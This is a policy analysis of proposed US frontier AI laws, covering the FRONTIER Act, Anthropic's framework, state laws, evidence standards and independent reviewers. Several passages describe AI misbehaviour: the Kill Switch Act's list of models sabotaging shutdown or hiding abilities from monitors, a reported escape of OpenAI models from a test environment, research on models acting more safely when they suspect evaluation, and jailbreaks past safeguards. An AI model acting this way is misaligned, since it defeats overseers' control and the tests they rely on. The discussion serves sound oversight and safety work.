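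A capability threshold would apply when a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. It wouldn't go out of date when training gets cheaper, and it would answer Newsom's complaint that a small model can be as dangerous as a large one. However, coverage would depend on test results, which gives developers that don't want to be covered a reason to test badly. Requiring tests for models above a low computing threshold could solve part of this problem, and the results would decide which further duties apply. Anthropic says a capability threshold may eventually make sense, but does not propose one.

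In June, an official cited a level of danger to explain why the government had singled out Anthropic. That level worked rather like a capability threshold, but no other developer could look up what it was.

### What developers would have to supply

Both texts would make developers write down how they manage catastrophic risk and then report on what happens.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's framework |
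|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | All covered developers publish and follow one, and certify compliance yearly |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers, at or before release | All covered developers, for general releases that are more capable or less protected |
| Regular risk report | Large developers send a confidential summary on internal use, normally every three months | All covered developers publish one at least every six months |
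| Incident report | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Within 15 days |
| Outside check | Yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verification organisation for very large ones | Regular review by an independent evaluator |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Rises with repeat offences and global revenue |

A safety framework is a company's written plan for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require the framework to explain how the company decides that an ability is dangerous, how it tests for that ability, how the results affect release and internal use, and how it secures the model's weights. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. A company that significantly changes its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days after the change.

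Developers usually call the report on a new model a system card. It describes the tests they ran and what the model can and cannot do. Anthropic would require one only for models on general release. Its own Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations, so it might not have needed a card, although the six-monthly risk report would have covered it. The FRONTIER Act requires a report whenever a developer lets outsiders use a model. For confidential national-security releases, the developer may send the report to the Under Secretary first and publish it later. Neither text gives officials time to read the report before the model is released.

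Risk reports cover all of a company's significant models. Anthropic's standard is that a reader of the public version should reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. The bill's regular reports on internal use go only to the government and to state attorneys general who ask for them.

Incident reports cover stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk. The FRONTIER Act makes any loss of control reportable, while Anthropic would require a report only if the loss caused death or injury. Anthropic's narrower rule would leave out many of the near misses that a regulator could learn most from. Neither text lists the discovery of a jailbreak, so Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would not by itself have been reportable under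 either.

The bill's yearly audit checks whether a company has kept to its own framework. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the company, and its fee must not depend on the result. The audit can find breaches of the framework but not whether the framework itself is too weak. For the very large developers, the bill leaves that question to the verification organisations.

Large developers would also have to register before they develop or operate a frontier model. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a properly completed registration, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

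### The state laws

Three states have passed disclosure laws, and Trahan's office says the bill would override all three. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

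New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

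The FRONTIER Act adopts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and, in broad terms, Illinois's audits. Its fines could be much larger than California's because each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that publishes its framework 90 days late could be fined $90 million. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and then only on the same narrow subjects. The July bill does not meet that standard on whistleblower protections.

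None of the three state laws lets an official stop a model because it is dangerous. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version that would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. The laws penalize developers only for failing to publish, failing to report or breaking their own frameworks. A developer could truthfully announce that its new model might help someone make a biological weapon, release it the same day, and stay within the law as long as its framework allowed the release.

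## How much evidence a restriction should need

A law that lets officials stop a dangerous model has to specify how dangerous the model must be, how sure officials must be of the danger, and who loses when the evidence is unclear.

### What each text requires

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill of July 2026, contains two tests, one for emergency orders and one for the regular assessments of very large developers. Anthropic's framework proposes a third. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill by Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), contains a fourth. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model.

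| Test | What someone must show | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, regular assessment | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer, in effect, to a licensed verification organisation |
| Anthropic's framework | A "significant risk of catastrophic harm" with safeguards on | The agency, using the developer's or an evaluator's findings |
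| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has already happened | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, this means the chance has to exist now, but the harm may be years away. A hosted model that could help someone build a weapon by 2028 would already qualify. The sponsors probably meant something narrower, though a court would have to guess how much narrower. The bill tells verification organisations to refer a failing model to the Secretary only if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and that limit would be pointless if every catastrophic risk counted.

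The assessment test is the only one of the four that counts a model's benefits. The verification organisation has to judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them, given how likely and how large each is. Taken literally, this allows a very useful model to be very dangerous. If customers gain $200 billion a year from a model, that far outweighs a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion disaster. The bill doesn't explain how to compare money with lives, or whether it matters that the people who gain are different from the people at risk. It also sets no penalty for failing the assessment itself. Because the emergency test leaves out benefits, a model could pass its assessment and still receive an emergency order.

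Anthropic's test applies to a model as deployed, with its filters and monitoring running, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can pass. Anthropic doesn't define "significant". The agency it proposes could also act without proving any danger if the developer had not published its reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. Otherwise, the agency has to point to a finding of danger in the evidence that the developer is required to produce.

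Anthropic's list of possible safeguards against overreach includes a rule that the agency may not act on its own assessment of risk. Under that rule, officials who learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak in June could not have acted unless Anthropic or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk. The rule would protect a company from a hostile agency, which Anthropic has reason to want. But it would also stop officials from acting on intelligence that no evaluator has seen, such as a report that a foreign group is preparing to use a model in an attack.

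The AI Kill Switch Act asks for much more before officials may order anything. One of its "covered incidents" must already have occurred:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
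- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. A lower standard, "evidence of a credible risk", appears only in a scheme of graduated controls, which the Secretary must consider requiring companies to build.

That exclusion fits badly with recent events. Lieu and Moran unveiled the bill after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. FindLaw reports that the hack took place during a security test. Red-teaming is the main kind of testing the bill excludes, and the bill describes it as happening in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models got out. The sponsors could easily have specified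 whether the exclusion still applies after a model escapes.

OpenAI's June blueprint, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, gives less to compare. It calls for institutions that can take in new evidence and update their standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical reading of the blueprint, objects that it describes the override of state law in far more detail than its measurement methods or threshold definitions.

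### What "adequate evidence" leaves open

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination". If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons.

The bill doesn't define "adequate", although its sponsors could have chosen from several standards in American law. "Substantial evidence" is as much as a reasonable person might accept in support of a conclusion. A "preponderance" makes the conclusion more likely than not, and "clear and convincing" evidence makes it highly probable. The sponsors did choose a standard elsewhere in the bill, which requires clear and convincing evidence from anyone who sues a verification organisation for wilful misconduct.

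Choosing a standard of proof would solve only part of the problem, because the bill requires officials to prove a risk, which is itself a probability. Suppose the Secretary is 90% sure that a model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The Secretary has met even a demanding standard, although the catastrophe will very probably not happen. Whether the order is lawful then depends on whether 3% is a "material" chance, and the bill gives no figure or method for deciding that.

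A technical assessment is also not guaranteed. Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare one that applies the department's published methods, but only if the department has published any that bear on the question. The emergency section doesn't require the department to publish any. If it never does, the Secretary could issue a final order without a technical assessment, and a developer at the hearing could then argue only about whether the remaining evidence was adequate.

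### Capability tests, and models that notice them

Capability evaluations are better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out, partly because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can tell evaluations from real use. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The researchers asked 12 models a few questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a test. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would earn 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The experiment doesn't measure whether models consider the question without being asked, or whether they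 act on the answer.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot, and searched their visible reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it showed suspicion and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they showed suspicion. If suspicion caused the difference, tests make these models look safer than they will be in use. But the most obviously staged scenes may also be the most obviously dangerous, which would make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test but still poured the liquid.

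Experiments that alter a model's beliefs about being tested are more informative, and their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. In one, researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by steering their awareness of the test, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A regulator therefore can't simply mark every result down by a fixed amount, but it can give less weight to a reassuring result when the test looked artificial, and it can ask for tests built from real use.

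### Trials with novices

A model with a dangerous ability may not help anyone do harm. An uplift study tests directly whether a model helps, by comparing people who have it with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

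Too few people finished to show that the models were harmless. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. The people with AI also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate a modest benefit overall, but acknowledge that it could be zero.

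AI made a much bigger difference to work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

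*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the laboratory evidence as mixed, but suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A trial in which novices did poorly with last year's models is therefore weak evidence about what a graduate student could do with this year's.

Amazon's study of one of its unreleased models shows how much the wording of a threshold matters (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The researchers recruited 527 people with limited training to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a search engine, some had the model, and some planned without the model and revised their plans with it the next day. Experts scored the plans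 without knowing which ones involved the model's help. The researchers counted the help as material only if it raised scores by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans.

The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. All four figures exceeded the study's 10% threshold, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A law that restricted models for "expert-level instruction" would therefore have applied to this model in all four fields, rather than only the radiological field, as under a law that required material uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and reports that it scored below the thresholds in a repeat test. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' estimates of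 what would have worked.

### Jailbreaks, incidents and safety cases

A jailbreak report shows that at least one way around the safeguards exists. In red teaming, testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Gupta and colleagues similarly describe its findings as existence proofs, which cannot show by themselves that a model gives non-experts systematic help. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the same help was available elsewhere, which was the main dispute over Fable 5.

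Under Anthropic's test, a jailbreak matters in proportion to the danger the model would pose without its safeguards. If that danger is small, getting past the filters changes little. But an easy, repeatable jailbreak refutes a developer's argument for release if that argument rested entirely on the filters holding.

Incidents are the most persuasive evidence because nobody has to argue about whether a test was realistic. But they are also the last evidence to arrive, and a lack of incidents proves less than it seems to. If a model runs for 100 days without trouble, the chance of trouble each day could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That might be good enough for a minor fault, but a few months without incident can't establish a low enough rate for an event that kills hundreds of people.

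A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. An AI developer might claim that releasing a model will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks a necessary skill, that its filters would block the help, or that attackers already have equally good alternatives. Each argument needs its own evidence. The six-monthly risk reports that Anthropic proposes would contain much the same material: the threats, the model's relevant abilities, the safeguards against each threat and the remaining risk.

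This format requires the developer to persuade the reviewer, who can see which assumptions to challenge. But the developer wants a particular conclusion, and each added assumption makes the argument less likely to hold. If a case depends on four independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, there is only about a 66% chance that all four are. The assumptions may also fail together. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the primary evidence for safety cases across the industry, so a model that behaves better when tested could undermine several parts of the same argument.

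### First illustration: when an order is worth its cost

None of these sources of evidence produces certainty, so officials need some way to decide how much doubt to accept. A simple rule weighs the harm an order would prevent against the harm it would do:

Restrict if p × r × L > C.

Here p is the chance that the harm happens if officials do nothing, and r is the share of that danger the order would remove. L is the loss if the harm happens. C is the loss the order itself would cause, including the work that customers can't do and the security flaws that defenders don't find.

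In an invented example, the loss is $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage, and the order costs $50 million. If the order would remove all of the danger (r = 1), it is worth issuing when p is above 5%. If four out of five would-be attackers would switch to another model, r is 0.2 and p has to be above 25%. If r is 0.05, p would have to exceed 100%, so no amount of evidence about the model's danger could justify the order.

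This is why it matters how much danger a model adds beyond what other models and sources already make possible (its marginal risk). Evidence that a model is dangerous helps estimate p and L but not r, and a fivefold change in r moves the threshold as much as a fivefold change in L.

The sources disagree about what to compare a model with. Amazon compared its model with a search engine, while Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's own open-weight model, with similar open-weight models. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, partly because it found no material expansion of the threat beyond those models. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for public information doesn't let a developer point to another AI model as the public source. The same model could easily give material uplift over a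 search engine but none over similar open-weight models.

Reflection's baseline can allow small increases in risk to add up to a large one. Suppose each of five new models makes an attack 10% more likely than the model before it did. Each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, yet the chance of an attack has risen by 61%. The FRONTIER Act's baseline avoids this problem, but it allows an emergency order that achieves almost nothing because attackers have five substitutes.

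The solution is to use different baselines for different decisions. When officials consider an order against one model, they should count the alternatives attackers would really have, including other AI models. When they set safety standards for every developer, it makes sense to leave other AI models out of the baseline, because they are part of the problem the standards address. The bill, however, uses one definition of catastrophic risk for both.

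Under this formula, a government can justify any order by multiplying a large enough loss by a guess. If the feared harm is a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the same $50 million order is worth issuing when p is above 0.005%, or one in 20,000. No test of an AI model can distinguish that chance from zero. The law therefore needs to require some evidence for p apart from the size of L.

### Second illustration: a good test that is usually wrong

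Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. These figures are also invented. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. So 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, are dangerous.

The test is still useful. A flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 32%, and a pass lowers it to less than 1%. But an official who treated a flag as proof would be wrong about two times in three. If a second test with the same accuracy also flags the model, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the chance rises to 81%. Independence is hard to get, because two tests may fail in the same way if they use similar questions or if the model recognises them both.

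To combine the two illustrations, suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing the $1 billion harm and a safe one has none. After one flag, the model has a 32% chance of being dangerous, so the chance of harm is 20% of 32%, or about 6.4%. Under the first illustration's figures, that is enough to justify an order that removes all of the danger, but far too little to justify one that removes only a fifth of it. Restricting a model can therefore be sensible even when the model is probably safe. A standard that required the model to be "more likely than not" dangerous would forbid such an order, however bad the possible harm.

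### Acting early or waiting

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts too soon may lock in policies that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

People who favor acting early can point out that good evidence takes time. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the models they had tested were more than half a year old. If a rule required a trial of that quality, the evidence would always be about the previous generation of models. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as allowing the release of a dangerous model's weights.

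The objection is that weak evidence can be found against almost any capable model. If suspicion is enough, the decision depends on whom officials suspect, and the second illustration shows how often an honest suspicion would be mistaken. The mistake may hurt the people defending against the harm in question, as it did when security teams lost Mythos 5. The best response is to reduce the cost of the early measure. If a short pause for more tests costs $2 million instead of $50 million, a 0.2% chance is enough to justify it in the first illustration, or 1% when attackers have substitutes. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short pause even when it can't justify a long shutdown.

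The argument for waiting is that evidence often improves quickly once people look for it. A second test can raise a suspicion from 32% to 81%, or largely dispel it. Companies may also share more of their findings if they don't expect to lose a product over the first bad result.

Evidence improves only if somebody collects it, and the developer controls most of what that takes, including the model, the usage records and the earlier test results. If the government must prove danger from scratch, a developer can protect its product by not looking hard for danger. Singer and colleagues see disclosure laws like California's as a way out of the dilemma, because companies have to reveal what they know and public bodies can check it. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could also block a developer's next model over a missing report. Both approaches make the developer produce the evidence, but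 the government must still show why it justifies a restriction. For open-weight models, the evidence has to come before release, and it is reasonable to expect the developer to supply it.

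## Independent technical reviewers

Developers produce most of the evidence about their own models, so someone else has to check it. In the Fable 5 affair, Amazon and two government bodies, the NSA and CAISI, did the checking. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models.

A good reviewer is independent of the developer and of any official who wants a particular answer. It needs technical skill, access to the model and the company's records, and enough staff to finish its review before the model is out of date. Current proposals rely on four kinds of reviewer.

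| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | Where it exists or who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | CAISI; the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from among the licence holders | Not specified, presumably the developer | FRONTIER Act |
| Private evaluator | The developer, unless an agency assigns one | The developer or a pooled fund | Voluntary audits; Anthropic's framework |
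| Examiner inside the company | The government | Presumably taxpayers | Banks and nuclear plants; several AI proposals |

### Government evaluators

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is a division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) reported. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, so its testers can measure the models' abilities separately from their filters.

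Britain's AI Security Institute has worked in a similar way since late 2023. It belongs to the government's science and technology department and has no legal power over developers. In September 2025, OpenAI described some results of this kind of testing. CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its testers could combine them with another attack to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute had a version of the model that did not refuse requests, along with confidential details of the safeguards, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. OpenAI's account reflects rather well on the company, but it describes specific faults that its staff had apparently missed.

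Neither institute can make a developer act on a finding. In 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American team reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had already released the model when the institutes published their report, and kept it on sale.

OpenAI's June blueprint would leave CAISI in an advisory role. CAISI could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and a developer could go ahead once a deadline had passed. If CAISI had too few staff to finish a review in time, the model could be released anyway, so its budget would matter as much as its legal powers. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have established CAISI in statute and given it its own funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also favours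 federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Developers don't pay CAISI, so it has no commercial reason to please them, but it does answer to a minister. When it tested Fable 5's safeguards, praise for the old ones would have embarrassed Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had signed the order and ran the department that CAISI belongs to. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers praised the old safeguards anyway, to their credit. But a law shouldn't rely on testers being willing to embarrass their minister. It could give the head of the evaluator a fixed term, or require the technical findings to be published before the minister decides.

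### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would make the very large developers hire a government-licensed private reviewer, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The steps below come from the July text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan's revised version still relies on IVOs, as does Senator Adam Schiff's separate MONITOR Act.

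To get a licence, a firm must submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In the plan, the firm must explain how it would test a developer's safety measures, check that the developer corrects any faults, and keep its own methods up to date with the technology. It must also describe its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary may consult expert panels, but can grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable risk in the models the firm assesses. No firm can honestly promise to ensure this, so the Under Secretary will have to interpret the requirement loosely or grant no licences.

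The firm must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. But the developer hires the IVO, and a firm that does only this work would earn all its income from the industry. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary. It doesn't settle whether a developer can replace its IVO after a bad report.

Once hired, the IVO can ask for the unredacted documents, records, systems and access to staff that it reasonably needs. This includes material about models that the developer uses only internally. The developer may impose narrow security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that even the best current outside assessments don't draw extensively on non-public information, whereas auditors in more established industries do.

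The IVO has to report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks call for it. Each report starts a timetable:

- On day 0 the IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, with any faults it found and the corrections it recommends.
- By day 14 the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
- Within another 7 days the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
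- By day 30 the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary with its own account, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The government and the developer receive the report at the same time, so the government sees the criticism before the developer can argue for softening it. The seven-day opinion is limited because the IVO may be assessing fixes that the developer has only promised. If a developer says it will install a better filter next month, nobody can test the filter yet. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the corrections were made or whether someone else can reproduce the IVO's findings.

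If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report. If it decides that a model fails the assessment in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. Both deadlines run from when the IVO reaches its conclusion, and the bill does not limit how long that may take.

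Suppose Anthropic had had an IVO in June 2026. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Amazon's warning, so an IVO that needed two days to reproduce the jailbreak would have been too late to inform it. The bill wouldn't have made the Secretary wait, since an emergency order doesn't require a referral. The Secretary could therefore have acted without consulting the one reviewer that already knew the company's systems. The bill could easily fix this by requiring the Secretary to ask the IVO for its view, even if the answer comes after a provisional order.

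#### Losing the licence, and immunity from suits

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it has lost its independence or if its methods have become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if the risks of models the IVO verified turn out not to have been controlled well enough, unless the IVO shows that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

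This gives an IVO a reason to report weaknesses, but also a reason to list every conceivable one. A report with 80 recommendations protects the firm that wrote it but does little to help an official who needs to know which two are urgent.

People harmed by a model would have little recourse against the IVO that assessed it. The bill makes IVOs immune from all claims over losses from a catastrophic risk, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the government's guidance cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct. If a model destroyed $2 billion of equipment without injuring anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO even if it had deliberately hidden the danger. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the daily fines in this part of the bill apply only to developers.

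A reasonable argument for some immunity is that few competent firms might apply without it, since a small testing firm could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe and insurers might refuse to cover it. But the bill could have excluded deliberate deception from that immunity. As the bill stands, the main penalty an IVO faces is losing its licence, and that threat is credible only if other firms can take over its work. If three IVOs served five developers, revoking one IVO's licence might leave one or two developers without a reviewer, so the Under Secretary would have a strong reason not to do it.

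The sponsors evidently expect a shortage of IVOs. Developers would have up to a year to hire one after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would have to report annually on how many IVOs exist, what keeps others from entering the market, and how independent they are. Fathom, which advocates this model, expects competing IVOs to keep improving their methods, with licenses revoked for bad work. But competition improves products when customers want better ones, and an IVO's customer is the company under review, which may want an easier test.

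Another weakness is that reviewers arrive late. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the decision. The bill makes developers and IVOs keep each assessment and its supporting material for five years, but this requirement doesn't make a company record, on the day it approves a release, who objected and why it went ahead. An IVO that asks about the decision five months later may get an account that makes it look more orderly than it was.

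### Evaluators chosen by the developer

In a voluntary audit, the developer chooses its reviewer. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December they promised to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

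Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that voluntary measures go only as far as companies allow, and that audits should be compulsory. Some companies go further than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. This helps because different testers find different faults, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite.

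Anthropic wants the law to require this kind of review. Within six months of enactment, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and the individuals doing the work would have to be free of major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, test the company's most capable models, and get reasonable answers to relevant questions. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO broader access to records, staff and systems, which would let it look for problems that the company's own reports leave out.

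Evaluators would have more freedom to speak under Anthropic's proposal, however. An IVO gives its report to the developer, which publishes a redacted copy. Anthropic would have the evaluator publish its own review, stating whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether it disagrees with any key claim about risk. The evaluator could not disclose confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer, including for its conduct during the review. Evaluators would also need security to match their access, because a small non-profit that holds a model with its safeguards removed would be an obvious target for thieves.

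#### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer that can choose its evaluator may look for an easy one. Suppose three qualified evaluators would catch a particular flaw 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. A developer that knows their reputations and wants a clean report will hire the third, so the flaw has only a 20% chance of being found. If the government picked one of the three at random, the chance would be 50%. Random assignment would also keep the two stricter firms in business.

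Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, for instance on the rigour of their public reasoning. An agency could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic also mentions pooled industry funding, and waiting periods before people move between evaluators and developers. A two-year wait would make evaluators more independent, but many of the people who understand frontier models best have recently worked at a frontier company, and their knowledge would quickly become dated while they waited.

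Credit rating agencies show what can happen without such protections. Investors paid for ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Banks that created mortgage securities could then hire whichever agency offered the best rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Poor models of the housing market also contributed, but the agencies had little reason to look for better ones while banks kept hiring them.

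In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate such securities, which is the remedy Anthropic proposes. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission did not adopt it, and by then the industry's customers were used to choosing their own agencies.

Better evidence that it could work comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study of 473 industrial plants that had to submit pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate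 reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied with the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that random assignment alone would be enough. Repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they are harder to arrange for AI because nobody can remeasure the chance of a catastrophe the way an inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. An agency could, however, plant a weakness in a model and see which evaluators find it. The results would be a better basis for rating evaluators than the quality of their prose, because a well-argued review can still be wrong.

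### Examiners inside the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short proposal from November 2026 that names no author or sponsor, would station a team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would see how the company works day to day, including when staff are arguing about a deadline, which outside evaluators who only visit could miss. They would have full access to the company's facilities and models and would check the safeguards while staff were still building the model. Their work would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

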